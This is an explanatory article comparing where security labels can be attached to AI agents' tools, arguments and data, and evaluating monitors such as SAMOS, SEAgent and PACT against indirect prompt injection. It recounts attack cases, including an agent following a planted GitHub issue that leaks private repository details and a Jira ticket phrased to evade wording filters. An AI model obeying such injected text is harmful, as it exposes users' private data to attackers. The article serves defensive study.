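# Where to attach security labels for AI agents: tools, arguments, resources or data items

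## What does a label on an agent's tool do, and what can it attach to?

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act, for example by searching files, fetching web pages or sending email. The model only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual arrangement the agent loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool. The request contains the tool's name and a value for each of its inputs, which programmers call arguments. The program decides whether to run the call. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

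Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate programs called servers. One server typically covers one service, such as GitHub or a mail system. In its July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the standard's main software kits. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, which takes one argument, `location`. The agent's software fills in "New York", and the server returns the temperature and sky conditions as text.

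A security label is a mark that a program outside the model uses to allow or block a data flow or tool call. Typical labels are "untrusted source", "private data" and "sink". Scanners look for dangerous combinations of labels before an agent starts work, and runtime monitors check labels while it works. A label can attach to a whole tool or to something much smaller, such as a single argument or data item, and this choice affects which attacks the check stops and how much ordinary work it obstructs.

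### How an agent comes to leak private data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned as one stream of text. Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably tell which part came from whom, and will often follow an instruction wherever it appears. An attacker who never talks to the agent can therefore try to give it instructions by leaving them in a web page, an email or a bug report that it will later read. This is called indirect prompt injection. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

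An injected instruction can steal data only if the agent can access private data and send it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Each is ordinary by itself, and most useful agents have all three. In labeling terms, an untrusted source is anything whose content an attacker may have written, and a sink is anything through which data can reach people who should not have it. A tool that only loads an image or fetches a web address is an easily overlooked sink, because the address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. The standard's maintainers note in a March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol (2026)) that whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can use in the same session.

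The best-known demonstration concerns GitHub, which hosts software projects in public and private repositories. On a public repository, anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) and read pull requests (proposed changes to the code). *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes how the company placed a malicious issue in a public repository. A user then asked an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue and followed its instructions, copying material from the user's private repositories into a pull request on the public one. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

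The researchers had set up these repositories themselves, so the case shows that the attack was possible but isn't evidence that it harmed anyone. Because every tool worked as intended, Invariant Labs treats the problem as an architectural one that GitHub could not fix by patching its server. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

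Within months, a similar attack worked on Cursor, a coding agent. Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) recounts how Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs carried it out through a ticket in the bug tracker Jira. At some companies, an outsider can create such a ticket just by emailing the support address. Simakov's ticket asked the agent to find "apples" rather than passwords or keys, and defined apples as long strings that begin with "eyj", as many login tokens do. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would find little to flag in that request. A label avoids this problem because it records where the text came from, which stays the same however the attacker words it.

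This is also why the check belongs outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, recommends that designers treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model may request anything, and a separate component permits or refuses each request. The labels, and the code that moves and reads them, must then be trustworthy too, because the check would be useless if an injected instruction could rewrite a label.

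### What a label records, and how labels combine

The integrity label records whether the content can be trusted. "Untrusted" reflects who could have written the content and does not mean that it is hostile; most issues on public repositories are honest bug reports. The confidentiality label records who may read the content. In its simplest form, it is either public or private. A more precise form is a reader set, which lists the people allowed to read the content.

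An agent constantly makes new text out of old, so there has to be a rule for the label of the result. The combined label is as untrusted as the worst of the inputs, and only people who may read all of the inputs may read the result. For reader sets this means taking the intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on putting such labels into working products, has the example of Alex, whose agent is answering email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to see them yet, has written as well:

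```
Priya's email: {Alex, Priya}      Marco's email: {Alex, Marco}
Reply that draws on both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

Marco is not in the intersection, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own authority. No attacker is involved here, but the same check that would catch a theft also catches an ordinary indiscretion. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

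Costa and colleagues write the rule in the notation of information-flow control, the older branch of computer security that these labels come from. They order the values so that trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret, and write the combined label of two inputs as ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, the lowest label that is at least as high as both. The lowest possible label is therefore (trusted, public) and the highest is (untrusted, secret). Combining inputs never produces a label lower than either input's. Releasing data more widely than its label allows requires declassification, an authorised decision to do so.

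This upward drift can leave a long-running agent able to do very little, because it will have read something untrusted and something private, and everything it writes afterwards may carry both labels. The build-up is usually called label creep, though *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it label explosion. People argue for attaching labels to smaller things largely because doing so might slow the build-up.

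### Four places to attach a label

The largest unit a label can attach to is a whole tool. A label might mark a web-fetching tool as an untrusted source or an email tool as a sink, and it applies to every call to that tool, whatever the agent passes in or gets back. Snyk Labs uses such labels in its toxic flow analysis to search an agent's list of tools for the dangerous combination of an untrusted source and a sink.

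A label can instead attach to one argument of a tool. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The task requires letting the page determine the body of the email, but the page must not determine the recipient. A label on the whole email tool cannot express this difference. A label on an argument records the argument's role in the call, which is whether it names a destination, gives a command or carries content. The monitor compares that role with the provenance of the value about to fill the argument, meaning the record of which sources the value came from.

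A resource label attaches to what the tool opens, such as a repository. The same file-reading tool can open a public repository or a private one, and the result's label depends on which one the agent opened. According to Microsoft, GitHub's own MCP server can now attach labels this way.

The smallest unit a label can attach to is a data item, such as a single email in an inbox or a single field of one search result. Tools usually return structured data in the form of a tree of named fields. Costa and colleagues let a label attach to any node of that tree, where it covers the node and everything beneath it. One label can therefore cover a whole result, or each field can have its own.

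*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how small a unit each label should cover among its open research problems. Conventional software has natural units to label, such as variables, files and processes, but a model works on a sequence of text fragments whose boundaries are unrelated to who wrote the text.

### Assigning, carrying and checking

The four levels describe where someone assigns a label, not where the label travels afterwards or where a program reads it. Descriptions of "fine-grained" security often don't distinguish these three things. Microsoft's post treats them as separate steps: labeling the data, propagating the labels, and checking them before acting.

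Assigning a label means deciding, for example, that issues on public repositories are untrusted. The agent's owner, the server's author or an automatic classifier may make this decision. Who makes it matters because a malicious server can describe itself as harmless. MCP lets a server annotate its own tools, for example with a hint that a tool is read-only, but the specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

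Carrying a label along with the data is harder, because the data passes through the model. When a model has read ten documents and writes a sentence, no one can yet reliably tell which of them influenced it, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. The simplest design therefore keeps a session label, one label for everything the agent has read so far, which each new tool result can raise. Microsoft's experimental support for labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, works this way. The alternative is to keep some data away from the model. The program stores a tool result in a variable with its own label and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a request to send an email, and the program fills in the contents when it makes the call.

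Even when an agent carefully carries labels along with data, the labels follow only the data it copies. If the agent chooses which public web page to open based on a private fact, someone observing the site can learn that fact even though the agent sent no labelled text. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would mean forbidding nearly every outward call after the agent has touched private data.

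A monitor usually checks labels just before a tool call. It may compare one label with one rule for the entire call, or check each argument separately. A scanner checks much earlier, before there is any data, so it can use only the labels on the tools.

A precise label assigned at the start is of little use if the system then merges it into a single session label. Conversely, a system that keeps labels separate can check each argument of a call separately, and this has caused at least one disagreement in the literature. Fan and colleagues class FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, among defences that make one decision about a whole call. Yet Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy for a messaging tool that requires the recipient to come from a trusted context but allows the message to draw on a web search. FIDES can enforce this because it labels variables separately, so each argument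 reaches the check with its own label. In the simpler planner described in the same paper, which carries one label for the conversation, all the arguments of a call share that label, so the policy could not treat the recipient and the message differently.

### Five tasks and a basic rule

A single invented agent with seven tools illustrates how the levels compare. It is not a published benchmark, although one of its tasks repeats the GitHub case and two adapt the email example of Fan and colleagues.

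| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `list_issues(repo)` | returns the issues of one repository |
| `get_file(repo, path)` | returns one file from a repository |
| `search_code(query)` | searches every repository the user can open, public and private |
| `create_pull_request(repo, body)` | proposes a change, visible to all who can see the repository |
| `add_comment(repo, issue, body)` | posts a comment on an issue, visible to the same people |
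| `fetch_page(url)` | returns the text of a web page |
| `send_email(recipient, body)` | sends an email |

The user owns public and private repositories. Strangers can read the public ones, post issues there and contribute code, so content from those repositories counts as untrusted. Only the user and trusted colleagues can read or write the private ones. Three of the five tasks are harmless and should be allowed, while the other two are attacks.

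| Task | What happens | Calls, in order |
|---|---|---|
| T1, harmless | The user asks for a fix to a public issue, and the fix needs only public files | `list_issues`, `get_file`, `create_pull_request`, all on the public repository |
| T2, harmless | The user asks for a summary of a web page and a private note, to go by email to a named colleague who may read the note | `fetch_page`, `get_file` on a private repository, `send_email` to the colleague |
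| T3, harmless | The user asks for a search of all repositories and wants one public result quoted in a public issue | `search_code`, `add_comment` on the public repository |
| T4, attack | The GitHub case: a public issue tells the agent to publish private files | `list_issues` on the public repository, `get_file` on a private one, `create_pull_request` on the public one |
| T5, attack | As T2, but the web page supplies the recipient | `fetch_page`, `get_file` on a private repository, `send_email` to the attacker |

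T2 and T5 use the same tools in the same order and may even send the same text. They differ only in the origin and value of one argument. T1 and T4 also use the same tools, but `get_file` opens a different repository in each. T3 is awkward for another reason, which is that the search returns private results along with the public one the user wants to quote.

The basic rule is to block a sink call when what feeds it is both untrusted and private. This follows Microsoft's policy for the GitHub case, which bars an agent from posting to a public channel when its context is both untrusted and private. Public text from strangers may go to a public place because it contains no secrets. Private data may go out when everything behind the call is trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to release it.

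Costa and colleagues describe two stricter rules. One permits a consequential action only if only trusted data influenced it, and the other permits sending data only to people who may read it. A system that enforces both will refuse more actions than one that enforces just the basic rule. It also guards against injected instructions to delete a file or propose bad code, which the basic rule ignores because they don't send private data anywhere.

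The meanings of "feeds" and "private" in the basic rule depend on how the labels are designed. Everything the agent has read in the session may count as feeding a call, or only the values in that call's arguments. "Private" may be a plain yes or no, or it may mean that at least one recipient is missing from the reader set. The same rule can therefore produce different results for the same task. Refusing T1, T2 or T3 is a false block, and allowing the final call of T4 or T5 is a missed attack.

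## What can a label on a whole tool decide?

An agent's tools are far fewer than the data items they can return, so someone can label every tool before the agent starts work. Scanners and monitors can then use these labels.

### Scanning for toxic flows

The best-known scanning method is toxic flow analysis, from Invariant Labs (2025). A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker can use to do harm even though each tool is harmless by itself. Invariant Labs argues that a security check has to consider every possible combination, because an agent, unlike an ordinary program, may call its tools in an order that no programmer wrote down.

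Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines three tool labels for data leaks, "untrusted content", "private data" and "public sink", matching the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. One tool may have all three. Snyk Labs uses AI classifiers to assign such labels. According to Snyk, its scanner sends the tools' names and descriptions for analysis, so the labels reflect what a tool appears able to do, not what it returned in a particular call.

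The analysis next builds a graph of the orders in which the agent might call its tools. It then searches this graph for sequences that would break security, scores them and reports them to the user (Snyk Labs, *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis*, 2025). Invariant Labs also defines a destructive flow, which needs only an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do permanent damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

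For the example agent, the labels look like this if each one covers the most that the tool can do:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | yes | yes | no |
| `get_file` | yes | yes | no |
| `search_code` | yes | yes | no |
| `create_pull_request` | no | no | yes |
| `add_comment` | no | no | yes |
| `fetch_page` | yes | no | yes |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes |

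Four tools can supply the untrusted content, three can supply the private data and four can send data out, which gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 ways to fill the three roles. One of these, `list_issues`, `get_file`, `create_pull_request`, is the sequence in both the GitHub attack (T4) and the harmless bug fix (T1). A scanner that runs before there is any data can't distinguish the attack from the bug fix.

Snyk is replacing the three yes-or-no labels in the issue code reference with scores. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of the scanner's documentation, marks version 0.5, which reports issue codes, for deprecation. Versions from 0.6 on report scored risk indicators. For Snyk's commercial platform, *Agent Supply Chain Security* lists risk indexes for "untrusted content", "private data" and "destructive capabilities", each scored from 0 to 1,000. The default policies raise an issue at 600, so the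 scores still lead to a yes-or-no decision. Each score describes a whole MCP server rather than a single tool. The list has no index for public sinks, so the scores cover only two of the three parts of a leak.

### The four hints in MCP

The annotations that MCP lets servers attach to their tools include four yes-or-no hints about behaviour, and Model Context Protocol gives each a default for servers that leave it out:

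| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | true |

The defaults for a tool with no hints are the worst-case values. Many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

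None of the hints marks private data, and `readOnlyHint` does not mean that a tool is safe from leaks. The example agent's `fetch_page` modifies nothing, so its server could truthfully describe it as read-only. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then let the agent send a secret out in a web address.

`openWorldHint` comes closest to the labels that a leak check needs, but it merges reading from outside with sending outside. It would be true both for `list_issues`, which brings in strangers' text and sends out little more than a repository name, and for `send_email`, which sends data out and brings in almost nothing. A monitor cannot use this hint alone to distinguish tools that should make the session untrusted from tools it should block after the agent has read private data. If it treats every such tool as both a source and a sink, sending an email makes the session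 untrusted, and an agent that has read a private file can no longer list issues. The hint also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

Several proposals would fix this. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an `egressHint` for tools that can send data outside the system, which would separate sending from reading. SEP-1913, a broader proposal from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations to a tool's responses as well as to the tool. Under its rules for combining annotations, a session's sensitivity can rise as results come in but never fall.

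None of this is in the standard yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up a group to discuss the proposals and lists four on its agenda, all of them still drafts then. They include SEP-1913 and SEP-1862, which is for checking a particular call before making it. The group can only recommend changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the 28 July specification lists no change to tool annotations.

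### SAMOS: two labels per tool and one per session

Besides a list of tools, a monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has read. SAMOS, which Grigoris Ntousakis built for a master's thesis at Brown University, can in principle do this with tool labels alone. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent's software and its MCP servers, so that every tool call passes through one program.

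Each tool has two labels, each either high or low. Read confidentiality describes the sources the tool reads from, and is high for a tool that reads private repositories. Write confidentiality describes the destinations the tool writes to, and is low for a tool that writes to public repositories. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and whoever deploys the agent can change them. The gateway also keeps a session label, which starts low unless the user declares the session confidential, and updates it with each tool call.

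Developers can also declare the network addresses, files, environment variables, other programs and software libraries that a tool needs to run. A policy could use these declarations to let confidential data flow to a less confidential tool only if that tool has no access to files or the network.

Ntousakis prefers labels on tools because labels on data are hard to assign and don't scale well. This argument has some merit, since a server offers a short list of tools while an inbox receives new messages every day. But the thesis cites earlier work for the difficulty of labelling data and does not measure it, and Ntousakis concedes that labelling every tool by hand may not scale either. The argument is also weaker for a service such as GitHub, which already records whether each repository is private.

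The thesis tests SAMOS on one case, the GitHub attack. When the agent calls `list_issues`, the gateway labels the session low because the repository is public. If the agent then follows the instructions in the malicious issue and tries to read a private repository, the gateway refuses because that would be a high read in a low session.

A normal confidentiality rule would allow that read, raise the session label to high, and refuse the later attempt to write to a public repository. SAMOS refuses the read itself because it treats "low" as a sign that a stranger may have influenced the agent, which is an integrity concern. One scale can track both confidentiality and integrity as long as everything public is untrusted and everything private is trusted. An agent that reads its own company's published handbook and then a private file has read nothing from an attacker, yet the same rule would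 stop it. The more dangerous error is to trust private data that a stranger wrote. If a stranger emails a support ticket into a company's private bug tracker, as in the attack on Cursor, the ticket comes from a high source. The agent could then read other private data, and only a check on the final write could prevent a leak.

The walkthrough also depends on information that a tool label doesn't contain. `list_issues` can open both public and private repositories, and the gateway labels the session low only because of the repository that the agent opened. Ntousakis discusses the same problem with `get_file_contents`, the GitHub server's tool for reading files, and suggests that the tool could return the repository's confidentiality along with the file. That would amount to a resource label. It would arrive only after the tool had read the file, so the gateway would have to withhold the result.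 Ntousakis also suggests that the developer could split the tool into one for public files and one for private files, but the agent would then have to choose the right one.

Without either change, someone has to give `get_file_contents` a single fixed label. "High" stops the theft but also stops the agent from reading a public file to fix a public issue. "Low" allows both the theft and the public read. Ntousakis claims that SAMOS blocks the attack while preserving the GitHub server's original functionality, which can be true only if the gateway can identify which repository the agent is opening.

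SAMOS begins a session when a client connects to a server, but the new Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification removed both protocol-level sessions and the opening handshake in July. A gateway outside the agent's software now needs another way to identify which calls belong to the same conversation.

### SEAgent: five attributes per tool

More detailed tool labels solve the problem of the single scale. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a monitor that gives each tool five attributes. Three describe the operation's object (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute) and sensitivity (low, moderate or high). The other two describe the result's integrity (trusted or unfiltered) and privacy (general or personal). This allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 labels, compared with four combinations of read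 and write confidentiality in SAMOS.

SEAgent records each round of work as a graph of agents, tools and databases, and checks the graph against a set of rules. One rule denies any path from an external tool with unfiltered results to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another denies any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the email tool, whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted. To limit label creep, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each round. If the next request needs earlier material, a memory component restores it with a record of where it came from.

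Ji and colleagues avoid basing their main rules on arguments, because an attacker may have manipulated the arguments. Their rule language still allows such rules, so an administrator could require an email address to belong to a trusted domain.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks with 74 tools, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues counted false blocks on a different benchmark, API-Bank, after rewriting its conversations as single requests. SEAgent wrongly flagged two tasks, both among those that needed three or more tools, which is 5.13% of that group. Because the attacks and the harmless tasks come from different benchmarks, the results do not show how much ordinary work SEAgent would block in the settings where it stopped every attack.

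In both false blocks, the agent had used a Wikipedia tool labelled "unfiltered" and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that in a real deployment, labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted would prevent such cases. It would, but strangers can edit Wikipedia, so an instruction planted in an article could then reach the health records without triggering the rule.

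### The worst-case rule

The trouble with the Wikipedia tool affects any tool whose results vary. One label covers every call, and an attacker needs only one call for which the label is too generous. The safe label for a tool that reads is therefore the combined label of everything it can return. In the example agent, `get_file` can open either kind of repository:

```
public repository:    (untrusted, public)
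private repository:   (trusted, private)
label for get_file:   (untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)
```

The label on `get_file` is both untrusted and private, although no file in either repository is both. A single call to the tool therefore puts the session in the state where the basic rule blocks every sink. For a tool that writes, the worst case is the widest audience it can reach, so `create_pull_request` counts as a public sink even when the agent uses it on a private repository.

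With these labels and one session label, the five tasks turn out as follows:

| Task | Session label before the last call | Last call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, harmless | untrusted and private after `list_issues` | `create_pull_request` | false block |
| T2, harmless | untrusted after `fetch_page`, also private after `get_file` | `send_email` | false block |
| T3, harmless | untrusted and private after `search_code` | `add_comment` | false block |
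| T4, attack | untrusted and private after `list_issues` | `create_pull_request` | attack stopped |
| T5, attack | untrusted after `fetch_page`, also private after `get_file` | `send_email` | attack stopped |

The monitor stops both attacks and all three harmless tasks. Choosing different labels for the tools would not help. T1 and T4 call the same tools in the same order, so a monitor that considers only tool labels must make the same decision about both, and the same is true of T2 and T5. If the labels let either harmless task through, they also let through the matching attack. T3 has no matching attack in the table, but an agent could easily run the same search and then quote a private result in the public comment. SEAgent's extra attributes have the same limitation because they too are fixed for each tool, although its optional checks on arguments could distinguish the attacks from the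 harmless tasks.

After listing a repository's issues once, this agent could not open a pull request, post a comment, send an email or fetch a web page for the rest of the session. The monitor could ask the user for permission instead of refusing, but the user would see the same warning for the bug fix as for the theft and would soon learn to click through it.

### Where tool labels are enough

Worst-case labels are more useful before deployment, when the owner wants to know what an agent could do. Because they overstate the danger, the owner learns more from a clean scan than from a warning. If the labels are right and none of the agent's tools can return private data, or none can send data out, then no sequence of calls can leak private data. A warning means only that the agent has the tools a leak would need.

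Such an inventory matters because users often combine servers from different suppliers, and the dangerous set of tools may exist only in the combination. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the method as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but rates it only "Assess". The inventory has gaps because Snyk assesses a local server by matching it against a catalogue. A server that isn't in the catalogue is listed with no risk assessment, so the lack of a warning doesn't mean the server is safe.

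A tool label works well during a session if the tool has only one kind of use. A tool that reads only the payroll database always returns private data, so a finer label would add little if the rule depends only on whether data is private. Labels for a tool's technical needs are also stable. Ntousakis gives the example of a tool that adds numbers, which needs no files or network connection. Whoever deploys it can run it in a container that has neither, and this restriction holds whatever arguments the agent passes.

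In the example agent, only `fetch_page` fits its tool label on every call, since every web page counts as untrusted and any URL can carry data out. `send_email` is always a sink, but whether it leaks anything depends on the recipient. For `list_issues`, `get_file`, `create_pull_request` and `add_comment`, the right label depends on the repository. A single call to `search_code` can return both public and private results.

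## When does the label belong on one argument?

T2 and T5 make the same calls and differ only in where the email's recipient came from. A monitor can allow one and stop the other by checking `recipient` separately from `body`. Fan and colleagues developed this idea in PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor they published in May 2026. They argue that an agent can safely read untrusted text as long as the text never determines an argument that carries authority, such as a recipient or a shell command.

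### How PACT checks a call

PACT gives each tool a contract with one entry per argument. The entry states the argument's role and the least trusted kind of source that may fill it. Sources have four levels of trust, from highest to lowest:

- trusted: constants that the agent's own software generates
- user: values from the user's request
- tool output: structured results from internal tools
- external: web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services

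Each of the six roles has a default minimum:

| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path, account | user |
| Command | shell command, query that changes data | trusted or user, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | trusted |
| Content | message body, summary, report | may accept external |
| Selector | object ID, filter | depends on the tool |
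| Control | overwrite flag, mode | set cautiously |

Every value also has a provenance tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩. O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level, and B is the set of checks it still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

```
merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩
```

In T2, the summary draws on the page and the note, so its sources are `fetch_page` and `get_file` and its trust level is external. Just before the call, PACT tests each argument separately. The value must meet the minimum trust level for that argument, none of its sources may be on the argument's list of forbidden origins, and all required checks must be complete. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

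The list of sources preserves information about origin that the trust level can lose. A tool's contract sets the trust level of whatever the tool returns, so a tool that reformats text can take in a web page and return the same words as "tool output". The set O still contains the web page. In an example from Fan and colleagues, web text passes through such a tool on its way to `deploy_config`. A monitor that checked only the latest step would classify the text as a harmless internal result.

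A value's trust level can rise only if a procedure named in the contract certifies it. The certificate covers particular roles and doesn't change the value's list of sources. Suppose the user writes "send it to Priya" and the agent looks up her address. The address is tool output, which is below the minimum trust level for a recipient. A lookup in the company directory could certify it as a recipient, but the certificate would not allow the agent to run it as a command.

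All of this depends on tracking where each value came from, but the model writes its arguments as plain text with no provenance attached, so PACT has to reconstruct it. PACT first looks for an exact match with the user's request or a field in an earlier tool result, then applies rules for recognisable transformations, and uses a language model for the remaining cases. If it can't determine the origin of an argument that carries authority, it treats the argument as low-trust. On 20 real MCP tools, this reconstruction was right 77.4% of the time, so the guarantees below apply to the rule and not to the deployed system.

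Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack. In a tool-selection attack, the agent calls a dangerous tool it should not call, using only trustworthy arguments. In a content-channel attack, the harm is in the text of an argument that is allowed to contain untrusted content.

### Why one threshold for the whole call fails

Fan and colleagues prove that some tasks defeat any monitor that holds all the arguments of a call to the same standard. Their proof uses simplified versions of T2 and T5:

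| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | user | web page |
| Attack | web page | web page |

Suppose the monitor blocks a call whenever its least trusted argument falls below some threshold. That argument is "external" in both calls, so a threshold above "external" blocks both, including the harmless one, and any lower threshold allows both, including the attack. PACT instead requires at least "user" for the recipient and accepts "external" for the body, so it allows the harmless call and blocks the attack.

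The flat monitor fails because it reduces the arguments to one trust level before it decides. Its single verdict on the call is not the problem, since PACT also ends with one.

The theorem also wouldn't apply to a monitor that checks the recipient's identity. The confidentiality rule from Costa and colleagues would block T5, because the attacker isn't allowed to read the private note, and allow T2, because the colleague is. A reader set can therefore partly replace an argument role in preventing data theft, but not in protecting a bank transfer. The account number in a payment isn't secret, but a wrong one loses the money, and only the number's provenance shows that a stranger supplied it.

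### Tests with perfect provenance

To test the rule separately from the reconstruction, Fan and colleagues gave each monitor the correct provenance. The 17 test cases covered email, messaging, files, code execution, calendars and calls to other services. They compared PACT with no defence and with their own reimplementations of two earlier systems. One is FIDES, from Costa and colleagues. The other is CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, in which one model writes a program from the user's request and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

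| Monitor | Harmless calls allowed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| FIDES, reimplemented | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

They then varied how detailed PACT's contracts were, again with perfect provenance. With the coarsest contracts, which require full trust for every argument, the agent completed 8.3% of harmless tasks. One threshold per tool raised this to 58.3%, and a separate requirement for each role raised it to 100%. PACT stopped every attack at all of these levels. Certificates could not improve utility further because it was already at 100%.

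These results follow almost directly from the theorem, because Fan and colleagues built the cases around calls that mix trusted and untrusted arguments and gave PACT the correct origin of each value. They also ran 50 other scenarios, 25 attacks designed with knowledge of the mechanism, 75 tests with up to 20 steps, and 30 attacks written after they had fixed the contracts. PACT made no mistakes. This is good evidence that the rule works as intended when its inputs are correct, although the same team wrote both the rule and the tests.

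### Tests on AgentDojo

The harder test is AgentDojo, where PACT had to write its own contracts and infer provenance. Fan and colleagues ran all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks on five models. Each cell in the table shows utility, the percentage of user tasks completed, followed by security, the percentage of attacks that failed.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
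| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 / 92.6 | 19.6 / 88.9 | 11.3 / 100 | 18.6 / 100 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 / 88.9 | 59.8 / 85.2 | 29.9 / 100 | 45.4 / 100 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 / 96.3 | 50.5 / 96.3 | 29.9 / 100 | 38.1 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 / 96.3 | 48.5 / 96.3 | 28.9 / 100 | 42.3 / 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 / 88.9 | 55.7 / 88.9 | 30.9 / 100 | 46.4 / 100 |

The paper reports PACT's security on both Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus as 100% in its table but 96.3% in its text. For Qwen-turbo, the lower figure is more likely to be correct, because a separate experiment in the paper lists PACT at 18.6% utility and 96.3% security, and 18.6% is PACT's utility on Qwen-turbo.

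PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL and 2 to 15 points fewer than the undefended agent. Its gain in security is harder to judge because the undefended agents already resisted most of the attacks. The percentages fit counts out of 27, so 88.9% means three attacks succeeded and 96.3% means one did. On any given model, PACT therefore prevented at most three attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals, and for an agent that resists all 27 attacks, the 95% interval starts at about 88%, roughly the rate for the weakest undefended agents.

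Another experiment tested whether argument roles improve on checking each argument without them. When every argument needed at least user-level trust, the agent completed 14.4% of tasks and no attack succeeded. When every argument could come from an external source, it completed 18.6% of tasks with 92.6% security, the same security as undefended Qwen-turbo. With roles, PACT completed 18.6% of tasks with 96.3% security. It completed four more user tasks than the strict version and stopped one more attack than the lax one.

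The role-free checks performed poorly, as the theorem implies. If every argument must meet the same minimum trust level, a call passes exactly when its least trusted argument does, so the monitor is again applying one threshold per call. The difference was larger under controlled conditions, where removing the roles cut utility from 100% to 40%. Removing the record of earlier sources did not change utility but cut security from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could then pass through an intermediate tool and appear trusted.

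Outside AgentDojo, the results vary with the kind of attack. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls, PACT and CaMeL both blocked all 1,598 attacks. In a week of use with 15 tools, PACT blocked 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a broader set of dangers, it stopped only 65.4% of the 136 data-leak cases. Fan and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to browser actions and to harms from retrieving information, some of which PACT does not try to prevent.

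### Do FIDES and CaMeL judge whole calls?

Fan and colleagues class both FIDES and CaMeL as systems that make one decision per call. For FIDES this is half right. It can hold a recipient to a stricter standard than a message, but Costa and colleagues' main rule for consequential actions combines the label of the tool call with the labels of all its arguments and requires the result to be trusted:

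```
ℓ_tool ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ ... ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, any confidentiality)
```

One untrusted argument is enough to fail this rule. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their AgentDojo tests "do not check tool arguments". FIDES can tell arguments apart, but its published tests therefore don't measure the benefit of doing so.

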